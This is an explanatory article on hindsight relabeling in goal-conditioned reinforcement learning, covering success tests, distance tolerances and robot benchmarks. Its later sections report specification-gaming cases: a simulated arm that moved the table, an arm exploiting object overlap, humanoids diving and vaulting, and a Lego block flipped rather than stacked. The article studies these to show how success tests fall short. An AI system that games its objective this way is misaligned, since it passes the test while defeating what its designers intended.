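# Whether hindsight relabeling changes what counts as task success

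## Goals, success tests and hindsight relabeling

Hindsight relabeling is a training technique in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The technique suits agents that are given a goal, such as a robot arm that has to push a block to a marked spot. When an attempt fails, the training software copies the record of the attempt, replaces the goal in the copy with something the attempt did reach, and trains the agent on the copy as a success. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known version. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) call it "ubiquitous" in settings where the reward depends only on whether the agent reached its goal.

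Every attempt ends in some state, so if the software can choose the goal afterwards, every attempt succeeds at something. Whether success still means what the person who set the task intended depends on two details that are easy to overlook: which features of the world define a goal, and how close an attempt must come to count as reaching it.

### Reinforcement learning with a goal as input

Researchers usually model the agent's world as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a numerical reward, and lands in a next state s′ whose probability depends only on s and a. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards in an attempt (an episode), with each successive reward multiplied by one more factor of γ, a number slightly below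 1, so that earlier rewards count for more. Many algorithms look for this policy by learning an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on.

The designer writes the reward function, and writing a good one is laborious. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite a robot that learned to stack one brick on another from a cost function with five fairly complicated terms, all of which needed careful weighting. A sparse reward avoids that work because it depends only on whether the agent has done the task, with no credit for coming closer. It leaves the method to the agent, which fits Sutton and Barto's maxim in *Reinforcement Learning* that a goal should specify what to achieve, not how. This freedom also lets the agent find methods, good or bad, that its designer never thought of.

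An ordinary policy is trained for a single reward function, so a robot that had learned to push a block to the 30 cm mark would have to start over for the 20 cm mark. *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) gave an early algorithm for changing goals that carried knowledge about one goal over to others. The modern form is a goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), in which a single neural network takes both the current state s and the goal g as inputs. The value estimate becomes Q(s, a, g).

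*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a compact representation that the network takes as input, paired with a goal-achievement function that "defines what it means to achieve the goal". Under this definition, a number such as 30 is not enough to specify a goal.

In most robotics work that function compares positions. The goal map φ takes a state to the features that make up a goal. A simulated robot's state holds joint angles, velocities, and the positions and rotations of objects, and φ might keep only the three coordinates of the block. The result, φ(s), is the achieved goal of state s, while the desired goal g is the one the agent received before the attempt. The tolerance ε is the distance within which a goal counts as reached. Together they give the reward, here in the form that *ACDC*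 (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, presents as typical:

r(s, g) = 0 if ‖φ(s) − g‖ ≤ ε, and −1 otherwise,

where s is the state after the action. The inequality is the success test. In the simulated tasks for the Fetch robot arm that Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, released, g is a point in space and ε is 5 cm.

The −1 per step also penalises delay. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* that maximising this return is equivalent to minimising the number of steps. If the block arrives after n failed steps and then stays put, the return is −(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) = −(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), whatever else happens along the way. With the γ of 0.98 that Andrychowicz and colleagues used, the return is about −9.1 if the block reaches the goal after ten failed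 steps and −50 if it never does.

A reward this sparse is clean, but an untrained agent can learn almost nothing from it, because every action gets a reward of −1 until the agent passes the test. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate this with a row of bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent must reproduce a random target pattern. Forty bits have about a trillion patterns, so random flipping almost never hits the target, and cleverer exploration does not help because the space is too large to search.

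The same problem arises in continuous tasks as the tolerance shrinks. In *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, Blier and Ollivier (2021) calculate that with noisy motion in n dimensions, the chance of landing within ε of a given point scales as εⁿ. Halving the tolerance in three-dimensional space cuts the chance to about an eighth of its previous value.

### Replaying a failure under another goal

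Hindsight experience replay, usually shortened to HER, extracts a learning signal from the failures. Its training loop runs as follows.

1. The software draws a starting state and a desired goal g. The agent acts until the episode ends, following its current policy with some random variation so that it tries new things.
2. The software stores every transition (state, action, reward, next state) together with g in the replay buffer, a large memory of past experience.
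3. It picks a substitute goal g′. The simplest choice is φ(s_T), the achieved goal of the final state s_T. A variant picks, for each transition, several states that came later in the same episode.
4. It computes the reward of each transition again, with g′ in place of g, and stores this second version next to the original.
5. The learner draws random batches from the buffer, originals and relabeled copies together. For whichever goal g a transition carries, it moves the estimate Q(s, a, g) toward r + γ · max Q(s′, a′, g), where the maximum runs over the possible next actions a′.

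Suppose a block slides along a straight track. The desired goal is the 30 cm mark, with a tolerance of 5 cm. Four pushes move the block from 0 to 12 cm, and the episode ends with the block 18 cm short of the goal. The software then relabels the episode with the goal "12 cm".

| Push | Block stops at | Reward for goal 30 cm | Reward for goal 12 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 6 cm | −1 | −1 |
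| 3 | 10 cm | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 cm | −1 | 0 |

The third push already succeeds under the new goal, because 10 cm is within 5 cm of 12 cm. If the block then stays where it is, the first push has a return of −1 + 0.98 × (−1) = −1.98. Under the old goal, every recorded push receives a penalty, and these penalties stay in the buffer. The buffer has no entry in which a block at 12 cm is rewarded for reaching 30 cm.

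The agent learns how pushes move the block. Because one network serves all goals, what it learns about reaching 12 cm also changes its estimates for 20 cm and may change those for 30 cm. Andrychowicz and colleagues compare this to a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right but would have scored if the net had been further to the right. As the agent improves, its attempts end in places harder to reach, so the substitute goals get harder too. On the bit-flipping task, a standard learner handled 13 bits without relabeling and 50 with it. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (2019) presents a later method that keeps the relabeling but has the agent simply imitate the relabeled attempts.

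Swapping goals after the fact is legitimate because the goal influences what the agent does but not how the world responds. The third push would have moved the block from 6 to 10 cm whichever goal the agent was pursuing. An agent with a 12 cm goal might have chosen different pushes, so HER needs an off-policy learner, meaning one that can learn from actions its current policy would not have taken.

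The argument can fail when outcomes depend on chance. Blier and Ollivier construct a counterexample by adding an action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. In hindsight, this action looks like a perfect way to reach whichever state the agent landed in. They prove that HER then overestimates the action's value for every goal, from every state in which the agent is not yet frozen. They also prove that HER is unbiased in deterministic environments where the agent can reach any target from any starting state.

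Plappert and colleagues had described nearly the same problem in 2018 and reported that they had not seen it cause trouble in practice. Relabeling itself causes the bias, which could be large in a highly random environment. The bias distorts the agent's estimate of how reliably an action leads to a goal, but it does not change the rule for deciding whether the agent has reached that goal.

### Every state satisfies some goal

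In HER, Andrychowicz and colleagues assume that, given any state, a program can easily find a goal which that state satisfies. Each goal g has a predicate f_g, equal to 1 for the states that satisfy g and 0 for the rest. There must be a mapping m from states to goals such that f_g(s) = 1 whenever g = m(s). This mapping is the same as the goal map φ. With a distance test the condition holds trivially, since φ(s) is at distance zero from itself. *GCHR* (2025), which builds on HER, notes that relabeled transitions earn their reward "by construction". A success rate computed over episodes relabeled with their own final states would therefore always be 100 per cent and would carry no information. Researchers instead score agents on new attempts at desired goals, where failure is possible.

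Relabeling also requires a reward function that the software can run again on old data. Colas and colleagues point out that in a traditional reinforcement learning problem, the agent receives rewards for the transitions it experiences but has no access to the function that computes them. Plappert and colleagues therefore designed an interface that reports the achieved goal and the desired goal separately and lets the training code call the reward function.

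Farama's *Multi-goal API*, the documentation of a software library that uses this interface, shows the swap in code. The example calls the reward function with the achieved and desired goals, then calls it again with the achieved goal in both places. The function also accepts a dictionary of extra information, which a designer can use to compute reward terms unrelated to the goal. These could include a penalty for collisions, but the designer would have to write it.

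The assumption that each state achieves exactly one goal suits positions better than chores. Matthews and colleagues criticize most benchmarks for relying on it by using target states or observations as goals. Many states of the laundry satisfy "fold the laundry", and any of them may also satisfy other goals. Their own test bed, an adaptation of the computer game Craftax, has 512 goals that many states can satisfy, such as standing next to a tree or holding five pieces of wood. When an agent meets several of these at once, a program cannot identify a single achieved goal.

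Even a simple position goal covers many states. In the simplest example from Andrychowicz and colleagues, a state is a pair of coordinates (x, y) and the goal fixes only x. The goal map is φ(x, y) = x, so every point on the vertical line x = 12 satisfies the goal "12". Their test requires exact equality. With x in centimetres, a tolerance of 5 cm would widen the line into a strip from x = 7 to x = 17. A block in the middle of a table and a block about to fall off the far edge both pass if they have the right x. A goal therefore defines a set of states, {s : ‖φ(s) − g‖ ≤ ε}, where ε is the tolerance, and an agent succeeds if it ends anywhere in that set.

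Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026) point out in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* that, in relabeling, a state the agent reached is evidence about every goal set that contains it. An episode that ends at (12, 60) shows how to reach x = 12, how to reach y = 60, and how to reach that exact point. Nothing in the recording favours any one of these descriptions. The designer picks one by choosing φ, normally before training starts.

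### What "redefining success" could mean

The phrase covers different kinds of change. The mildest is a change to the goal attached to a recorded attempt, which is the only change relabeling makes. In the block example, the goal in the copy changes from 30 cm to 12 cm, while the goal map, the distance measure and the 5 cm tolerance stay the same. If someone asks the trained agent for 30 cm and the block stops at 12 cm, the agent has still failed.

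A designer could instead change the success test by using a different goal map, another distance measure, or a looser tolerance. With a tolerance of 20 cm, the block at 12 cm would have counted as reaching the 30 cm mark without any relabeling. Experiments by Vélez García and colleagues show how much this choice matters. Many works use the whole state as the goal, as *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) notes, although the framework also allows other kinds of goals. For a robot placing a cube, a full-state goal means that success in training requires the right arm pose, gripper setting and velocities as well as the right cube position, while the benchmark's own test depends only on the objects.

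Agents that learned from full-state goals passed the benchmark's test in 24.5 per cent of attempts, averaged over the manipulation tasks and several learning algorithms. The rate rose to 55.0 per cent when the training software varied which coordinates counted, and to 60.6 per cent when it used exactly the benchmark's coordinates. In simple mazes, where the state holds little besides position, the three versions scored within half a point of one another. All the agents trained on relabeled data, so the differences come from which coordinates counted in training, not from the relabeling.

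No success test captures everything the designer wants. *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) made this point about planning programs long before HER. A goal divides the possible states of the world into those that satisfy it and those that do not, whereas people rank outcomes much more finely. In the paper's example, a hungry monkey's goal is to have bananas. Outcomes in which it has them can differ in how long it took to get them, how good they are, and whether it slipped on a peel along the way. Some of these outcomes are worse than some in which it has no bananas.

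Wellman and Doyle conclude that a goal is only a convenient approximation to preferences. They define a condition as a goal if, all else being equal, it is at least as good for the condition to hold as not to hold. But an agent usually changes other things as it pursues a goal.

Practitioners tend to treat relabeling as neutral on both counts. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes it as adding learning signal "while preserving the semantic meaning of the original task structure". Andrychowicz and colleagues give binary success or failure as an example of the metric "we truly care about", which in effect equates the test with the designer's purpose. Both remarks are easy to accept for a block on a bare track, but harder to accept without evidence for a robot among breakable objects or an agent whose goals are pictures or sentences.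 Relabeling requires goals that a program can compute from any state, which might lead designers to success tests they would not otherwise have chosen. When an agent passes its test in a way the designer would reject, there is still the question of whether it would have behaved any better if trained on the same test without relabeling.

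## Distance thresholds in simulated robot tasks

Much of the evidence about hindsight relabeling comes from a small family of simulated robot tasks in which success means getting something within a set distance of a target. Plappert and colleagues released two groups of these tasks in 2018. In one, a Fetch robot arm with a two-fingered gripper moves objects on a table. In the other, a Shadow Dexterous Hand, a robot hand with 24 joints, moves its fingertips to target positions or turns an object on its palm.

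### What the goals contain

| Task | The goal contains | Tolerance | The goal omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch: reach | Gripper position | 5 cm | Speed, pose of the arm |
| Fetch: push, slide, pick and place | Object position | 5 cm | Object's rotation and speed, gripper position |
| Hand: reach | Positions of the five fingertips | 1 cm on average | Joint angles, speed |
| Hand: block, egg | Object position and rotation | 1 cm and 0.1 radian (5.7°) | Speed, finger positions |
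| Hand: pen | Pen position and the direction it points | 5 cm and 0.1 radian | Rotation about the pen's long axis, speed, finger positions |

In the Fetch tasks, the agent observes the object's rotation and speed, but neither affects the reward. The agent can therefore succeed by rolling a box to the target, and Plappert and colleagues describe the usual pushing behaviour as a mixture of pushing and rolling. It doesn't matter if a plain box ends up on a different face, though this would be a problem with a full cup.

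The success tests for the hand tasks also have gaps. A 1 cm limit on the average error across five fingertips allows one fingertip to be almost 5 cm off if the other four are placed perfectly. Some versions of the block and egg tasks set a target rotation but no target position, so the test doesn't require the object to still be in the hand.

The designers of the pen task deliberately left rotation about the pen's long axis out of the success test, because it doesn't change where the pen points. Relabeling automatically applies the same test, so the agent doesn't need to learn to control that rotation. This omission would be a mistake for a fountain pen, whose nib has a right way up.

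For the pen, the 2018 report gives a tolerance of 5 cm, while Farama Foundation's *Manipulate Pen*, the documentation for the maintained version, gives 1 cm. The difference matters because the software places the target close to where the pen starts, at most 4 cm away on one axis and 6 cm on each of the others. With a 5 cm tolerance, the pen would already be close enough to about half of these targets before the hand moved, leaving only the rotation to fix. With a 1 cm tolerance, this would be true of about one target in 180.

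### The experiments behind the first results

The Fetch tasks grew out of Andrychowicz and colleagues' first experiments with HER on a simulated arm, which used three tasks. In pushing, the arm moves a box across a table with its fingers locked. In sliding, it hits a puck toward a target beyond its reach, and friction has to stop the puck there. In pick-and-place, it lifts a box to a target in the air. Each episode lasted 50 steps, or one second of simulated time. They trained the arm with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a standard off-policy algorithm for continuous movements, and averaged the results over five runs with different random seeds.

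In "Hindsight Experience Replay", an episode succeeded if the object ended within 7 cm of the goal in pushing and pick-and-place, or within 20 cm in sliding. Both tolerances are looser than the 5 cm used in later tasks. The sliding tolerance is generous because the targets lay in a 60 cm square, where a puck that stopped at a random point would pass about 26 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent under a 5 cm tolerance.

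Without relabeling, DDPG solved none of the three tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting rarely seen states brought some progress, but only on sliding. With HER, the agent solved pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly. On sliding, it came close to perfect only when the substitute goals were drawn from later in the same episode. That variant did best with four or eight substitutes per transition. HER also beat plain DDPG when every episode had the same goal. All these scores come from attempts at desired goals, so relabeling made the agents better at the task the designers had set, at least as the test measured it.

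Andrychowicz and colleagues then replaced the pass-or-fail reward with distance-based rewards. The best of these was −‖g − s′‖², where s′ is the object's position after the action. To their surprise, the agent solved none of the tasks with any of these rewards, with or without HER. One explanation they give is that a distance reward and the success test measure different things. Suppose one agent always leaves the box 8 cm from the goal, while another places it exactly on the goal half the time and misses by 20 cm the other half. The first earns the better reward because its average squared error is 64 cm², compared with 200 cm² for the second. But the first never passes a 7 cm success test, while the second passes half the time.

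Their other explanation is that a distance reward may hinder exploration. It penalises every push in the wrong direction, so an agent that cannot yet control the box may learn not to touch it. They saw this in some runs.

Plappert and colleagues later found a milder version of the result. HER could learn from distance rewards, but it did better with sparse ones. Without relabeling, distance rewards were typically easier to learn from than sparse ones. They suggest that a value estimate is simpler to learn when it only has to separate success from failure. They also point out that a distance reward favours moving the object straight toward the goal, when it may be better to get a proper grip first. Relabeling thus gives designers a practical reason to prefer a pass-or-fail test, which also means accepting whatever that test doesn't measure.

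The 2017 paper also reports a small trial on a physical robot, in which the pick-and-place agent, trained only in simulation, succeeded in 2 of 5 attempts. It had learned from exact positions, so small errors in the camera's estimate of the box's position caused it to fail. After Andrychowicz and colleagues retrained it with random errors of about 1 cm in its observations, it succeeded in 5 of 5. The improvement is plausible, but an agent with a true success rate of 55 per cent would succeed in all five attempts about one time in twenty.

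An appendix reports that the agent learned an unintended way to complete the pushing task. The simulator allows objects to overlap slightly, and the agent pressed the box into the table so that the contact forces popped it out onto the target. The test counted this as a success because the box ended up in the correct position. The researchers stopped the behaviour by adding a penalty, unrelated to the goal, for the depth of any overlap. It is hard to say how much relabeling contributed. The same test would also reward the trick in ordinary training, but the agent without relabeling never learned to push at all, so there is no comparison.

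### How much five centimetres allows

The boxes in the 2017 experiments were 5 cm wide. With a 5 cm tolerance, a box can sit a full width off target, with no overlap with its intended place, and still count as a success. The table below shows what other tolerances would allow. The last column gives the share of the 30 cm square pushing area that lies within the tolerance of a target well away from the edges.

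| Tolerance | A 5 cm box shifted sideways by the full tolerance | Share of the square that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 cm | Misses its intended place by a 2 cm gap | 17.1% |
| 5 cm | Just touches its intended place | 8.7% |
| 2.5 cm | Half covers it | 2.2% |
| 1 cm | Covers 80% of it | 0.3% |

A tighter tolerance makes success rarer but more meaningful. On a flat table, reducing the tolerance from 5 cm to 1 cm cuts the chance of succeeding by luck to 1/25 of what it was.

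Some episodes count as successes before the arm moves. If the software draws the box's position and its target independently from the same square, they start within 5 cm of each other in at most 8.7 per cent of episodes, the figure in the table. Andrychowicz and colleagues discarded such episodes. Farama Foundation's *Push*, which documents the maintained version of the task, describes no such check. It does describe a rule that the box must start at least 10 cm from the gripper, which makes starts near the edges of the square more common. Near an edge, part of the 5 cm circle around the box falls outside the square, where no target can be drawn, so the overall rate drops to about 6.9 per cent. An arm that never touched the box would therefore succeed in about 7 per cent of episodes, and a reported success rate near that level is not evidence of learning.

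A tight tolerance gives the agent fewer successes to learn from. In the earlier example of the block on a track, a 1 cm tolerance would count only the fourth push as a success for the 12 cm goal, whereas a 5 cm tolerance also counted the third. Relabeling partly offsets this, because an episode relabeled with its own final state still contains at least one success. Designers who use it therefore have less need for a loose tolerance to get learning started, though it does not guarantee that the agent will learn to reach the desired goal to within 1 cm.

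A task's difficulty depends on more than its tolerance. The pen task has the loosest position tolerance of the hand tasks in the 2018 report, yet Plappert and colleagues singled it out as especially challenging and could not fully solve it. The pen easily falls off the hand or gets stuck between the fingers.

A strict criterion can also mislead the learner when outcomes depend on chance. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) analyses agents that learn by imitating their successful episodes, where success means that the total reward exceeds a threshold. Such a threshold can speed up improvement, up to a point, by giving more weight to actions that affect the outcome. But performance can get worse if the threshold departs too far from the real objective, and earlier studies found that very high thresholds select for luck. With a very small tolerance on a slippery table, an agent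 might similarly copy hits that left the object in the right place by luck.

No single tolerance is obviously right, so papers can report success at several. *PhysiCalWorld* (2026), which tests a way of calibrating learned physics models, plots success on the Fetch sliding task against the tolerance, so readers can see whether one method's lead depends on the cutoff. Its headline results use a tolerance of 3 cm, measured where the puck stops. Plappert and colleagues had earlier suggested making the tolerance an input to the value network, so that a single network could learn value estimates for both strict and loose tolerances.

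### A puck that slides through its target

Whether an episode counts as a success also depends on when the software checks the distance. Suppose a puck has to reach a target 60 cm away, with a tolerance of 5 cm, in an episode of 50 steps. The arm hits the puck too hard, so it slides over the target, slows steadily, and stops at 75 cm after 25 steps. It is within 5 cm of the target only at steps 13, 14 and 15.

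| Rule for success | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Within 5 cm at any step | Success |
| Within 5 cm at the last step | Failure |
| Within 5 cm throughout the final second | Failure |
| Within 20 cm at the last step, as in the 2017 sliding task | Success |

The same choice affects what an agent learns. With a reward of −1 for every step outside the tolerance and no discounting, the hard hit earns −47 over the whole episode. A gentler hit that stops the puck on the target doesn't bring it within 5 cm until step 16, but the puck stays there for the rest of the episode, so the total is −15. If the episode instead ends as soon as the puck first reaches the target, the agent does better to overshoot, because the hard hit earns −12 and the gentle one still earns −15.

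Farama Foundation's *Slide* describes the maintained version of the sliding task, in which reaching the target never ends the episode and the puck is supposed to stay there indefinitely. An agent can therefore collect more reward by making the puck stop at the target.

Relabeling can have the same problem. The variant that draws substitute goals from later in the episode might pick the 50 cm mark, which the puck crossed at speed. If the relabeled copy runs to the end of the episode, it still contains penalties for the steps after the puck moved on. If the software ends the copy at the first arrival, it records the overshoot as a complete success. Farama's documented interface also lets the training code recompute whether the episode should have ended under the new goal. When it does, relabeling follows the designer's timing rule.

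Researchers have never agreed on when in an episode success should count. Andrychowicz and colleagues used an end-of-episode rule for moving objects, but counted success at any step in their bit-flipping experiment. *Exploration via Hindsight Goal Generation* (2019) kept their rule for moving objects. *To the Max* (2024) counted a Fetch pushing or sliding episode as successful if the object reached the goal at any point, and doubled the episode length to 100 steps. Success rates from these two later papers are therefore not comparable. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains robots with rewards from a model that watches video, also counts success at any step, so briefly lifting an object is enough. It describes this as consistent with earlier work on robots that learn by trial and error.

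*Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead reports both how often the agent reaches the goal at least once and how much time it spends there. These measures can differ widely when an agent overshoots or loses its balance on arrival. For example, in a simulated humanoid maze task in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the paper's method reached the goal in 8.4 per cent of episodes but averaged only 3.6 of 1,000 steps near it. If all that time came from the successful episodes, they averaged about 43 steps near the goal. On an easy pushing task, where the same method succeeded in 55.4 per cent of episodes, the corresponding figure is about 540 steps. Under an any-step rule, successful episodes in both tasks count the same.

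### What current benchmarks check

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used set of tasks for agents that learn only from recorded data. The training goal is a complete state of the simulated world, and the formal objective rewards only an exact match. The success test used for evaluation checks much less of that state. In the mazes, it depends on the agent's distance from the goal location, or the ball's distance in the soccer task, and the agent's joint positions do not matter. In the manipulation tasks, it depends only on the objects, and even a cube's orientation does not matter. The episode ends as soon as the test is passed.

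The official tolerance for cubes is 4 cm. Vélez García and colleagues, who ran the experiments on full-state and partial goals described earlier, wrote a separate test for a cube's orientation, with a tolerance equivalent to about 20°. They too count an episode as a success if any state in it passes, and call this the standard convention. Park and colleagues also supply versions of the tasks in which the goal contains only the coordinates that the evaluation uses. These versions remove the mismatch between training and evaluation, but someone must decide in advance which coordinates matter.

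Powderworld, one of the OGBench tasks, has no objects to measure. The agent draws a target picture on a 32 × 32 grid with simulated materials such as sand, water and fire. A pixel of the target counts as correct if the drawing has a match for it within one pixel in any direction, so a line drawn slightly to one side can still be correct. The drawing passes if the number of unmatched pixels is below a threshold. Unmatched pixels count the same whether they are scattered or sit together in the most important part of the picture.

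*LeWAM* (2026), a paper on robots that plan with a learned model of the world, shows that an object-only test can record what it calls spurious successes. It includes two blind controls, one that does nothing and one that acts at random. In one episode on the OGBench cube task, the gripper never reached its position in the goal image, but the test recorded a success because the cube stayed within 4 cm of its own goal throughout. *LeWAM* therefore also requires the gripper to finish within 4 cm of its goal position, which reduced the success rate from blind control to 2.7 per cent.

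The correction changes the task as well as the score. An agent that places the cube correctly and then moves its arm away would now fail, even when only the cube's position matters. Discarding episodes whose goal is already satisfied at the start, as Andrychowicz and colleagues did, would exclude many of the same empty successes without adding a requirement about the arm.

Some recent tests set fairly loose distance thresholds but require the robot to stay within them for a period of time. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses language models to write training set-ups for robots and tests the resulting agents. For reaching, the end of the arm must stay within 10 cm of each of three targets for the final second allotted to that target. For lifting, the object must stay within 5 cm of its goal and more than 4 cm high for the final second, and its height must never drop below −5 cm before then.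 An agent passes only if it meets every condition in at least 16 of 20 episodes.

These conditions apply only to evaluation, so they do not reduce the learning signal from the training reward. However, the agent does not learn from them to hold the object steady. Unless the training reward separately encourages this, the stricter score measures only how often the agent happens to do it.

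## A robot arm that moved the table and a humanoid that threw itself at its target

In the Fetch pushing task, an attempt succeeds if the block ends up near the target, however it got there. In 2018 a user named Chopra reported that an arm trained with hindsight experience replay got the block there by moving the table instead of pushing the block.

### The table that carried the block

Chopra posted the report on the GitHub page of Gym, the OpenAI software library that contained the task. Krakovna (2018), in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, had begun to collect such cases, in which an AI system meets its stated objective without doing what its designer wanted. The spreadsheet of cases, *Specification Gaming Examples*, describes Chopra's in one sentence, as an arm that had to slide a block to a target position on a table and did so by moving the table itself. The entry has no video,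 no success rate, and no explanation of what in the simulator let the table move or whether anyone fixed it. It is evidence that an agent moved the table at least once, but not of how often agents do so.

The trick passes the success test because of how the task measures positions. In the maintained version that Farama Foundation documents, the block's position is in global coordinates, measured from a fixed point in the room. The target is the gripper's starting position plus a random offset, at the height of a block on the table, so it doesn't move with the table. If the table slides 12 cm with the block on it, the block's coordinates change by 12 cm, just as if the gripper had pushed it that far.

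A simulated table can slide only if the physics model leaves it free to move. Fixing it to the floor would prevent this without changing the reward. The version history in Farama's documentation starts at v1, one version after the FetchPush-v0 that Chopra used. The later bug fixes it lists concern the starting state and the reset between episodes, and none mentions the table.

Real tables move, so a designer may want to leave the table free but stop the robot from succeeding by dragging it. Replacing the pass-or-fail reward with a distance reward wouldn't help. Farama's distance reward is the negative distance between the block and the target, and dragging the table shrinks this distance as well as pushing the block does.

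The designer could instead measure the block's position relative to the table, so that moving the table with the block on it doesn't count as progress. But then the arm might press down on the block to hold it still and drag the table underneath it.

A safer fix is to add the table's position to the goal. Every desired goal would then specify the block at the target and the table where it started. If the arm accidentally drags the table 12 cm, the relabeled copy gets a goal with the table 12 cm out of place. The copy still counts as a success, but for a goal that nobody will request. The agent may learn from it how to move tables, without learning to move them to satisfy the designer's request.

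The original goal map was adequate only if the table couldn't move. A designer who leaves a feature out of the goal assumes that the agent can't change it, or that nobody will mind if it does. The simulator can make that assumption false without any change to the reward code.

### A humanoid that fell, walked and vaulted

The humanoid case is much better documented. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots with neural networks between 4 and 1,024 layers deep. Networks for tasks like these usually have two to five layers.

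As in the arm tasks, a goal may include only some of the numbers in the state. The reward is 1 only when the agent is near its goal, and the score is the number of steps, out of 1,000, that it spends there. Wang and colleagues take the tasks, including the exact goal features and distances, from JaxGCRL, an existing benchmark suite.

Their training method is contrastive: one network, the critic, learns to tell which goal belongs with a given state and action, where the right answer is a state that came later in the same attempt and the wrong ones come from other attempts. A second network, the policy, learns to choose actions that the critic matches strongly with the goal the agent has to reach. Hindsight relabeling is thus part of the method from the start, since every right answer is a goal that the agent did reach. The reward plays no part in this training. In its place, the critic estimates

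Q(s, a, g) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ pₜ(g | s, a),

where pₜ is the probability density of being at goal g after t steps. An action therefore has a high value if it leads to the goal early and often.

Deeper networks scored far better on every task. The gains were largest for the humanoid, whose state contains 268 numbers, compared with 17 in the easy arm-pushing task.

| Task | Steps near the goal, 4 layers | Steps near the goal, 64 layers |
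|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, no maze | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |
| Arm pushing, easy | 308 | 762 |

The humanoid's behaviour also changed with the number of layers. With 4 layers, it either fell or threw itself toward the target, while with 16 it walked upright into the goal. In the U-shaped maze, the 64-layer humanoid struggled to get around the wall in its way and collapsed. With 256 layers, it either folded forward and launched itself over the wall or sat on top and wriggled across.

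The dive hardly worked, even though it looks like a cheat. It scored 12.6 steps out of 1,000, and a humanoid that threw itself at the target and stayed near it would have scored in the hundreds. Most likely it fell short, or passed through the goal area and tumbled out. The low score reflected how badly the shallow network had learned the task.

Whether diving could be the best policy depends on what the goal includes. Suppose the humanoid gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends near the goal, and the discount factor is 0.99, the value Wang and colleagues used.

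| Attempt | Discounted return |
|---|---|
| Dives, arrives at step 30, rolls out of range 10 steps later | 7.1 |
| Walks, arrives at step 100, stays | 36.6 |
| Dives, arrives at step 30, lies there for the rest of the episode | 74.0 |

Walking earns more than diving at the target and rolling away, even though the reward doesn't include posture, because an upright humanoid can stop. But a humanoid that landed on the target and lay there would earn twice as much as the walker. This would be a full success if the goal contained only a position on the ground, but could be a failure if the goal also included the height of the torso.

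By the same arithmetic, vaulting over the wall is a better policy than walking around it. *Self-supervision unlocks depth scaling in reinforcement learning*, a Princeton University article about the work, describes humanoids catapulting themselves over the wall to reach the goal faster. With a discount factor of 0.99, a humanoid that arrives 100 steps sooner and stays at the goal gets about 2.7 times the return.

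Nobody objected to the vault, which Wang and colleagues present as a new ability in a paper that won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Yet the humanoid, like the arm that moved the table, reached the goal in a way that the task's name doesn't suggest, and both passed the test fairly. A designer who had built the maze to test whether a humanoid can navigate corridors would have rejected the vault, just as the pushing task's designers would presumably reject the moved table. The goal, the goal map and the tolerance would be the same whether or not the designer liked the result.

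### Why the best policies stay the same

The reward at each step depends only on φ(s), the achieved goal, and g, the desired one, so two attempts that pass and fail the success test at the same steps earn the same return, whatever else happened in them. An attempt in which the block reaches the target after ten failed steps and stays there earns the −9.1 calculated earlier, whether the arm pushed the block or dragged the table. If dragging took only eight failed steps, it would earn −7.5, and the best policy would be to drag the table.

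Relabeling doesn't alter this comparison. The values of the best policy satisfy the equation

Q*(s, a, g) = E[r(s′, g) + γ · max Q*(s′, a′, g)],

where E is the average over the next states s′ that can follow action a. The equation contains the reward, the discount factor and the way the world responds to actions. It contains nothing about how often goal g appears in the replay buffer, or which goal the agent was pursuing when the software recorded a transition. Those are the only things that relabeling changes. An ideal learner, one that solved the equation exactly for every goal, would end up with the same best policies with or without it.

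Blier and Ollivier proved that HER is unbiased in deterministic worlds. Under the proof's conditions, Q* is a fixed point, meaning that if the learner's estimates already equal Q*, the updates from original and relabeled data average out to zero, so the estimates don't change. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a learner with a large neural network will reach Q*.

On this argument, the arm moved the table because the success test was used with a table that could move. If so, similar tricks should turn up without relabeling, and they do. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes an agent in a pinball video game that nudged the virtual table so that the ball repeatedly passed over a high-scoring switch. The agent earned points and had no goals to relabel. The list also includes virtual creatures that Karl Sims bred for speed in 1994, which grew tall and gained speed by falling over, much as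 the humanoid later threw itself at its target.

Hand-written rewards have the same weakness. DeepMind (2020) describes a robot arm that had to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. Andrychowicz and colleagues cited the five-term cost function from this brick-stacking work to show how laborious reward design can be, but all that work didn't prevent the arm from exploiting the reward.

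### Where real learners depart from the ideal

The argument shows that relabeling doesn't change which policies are best, but it leaves open which of them an agent will learn, and whether it will learn any of them.

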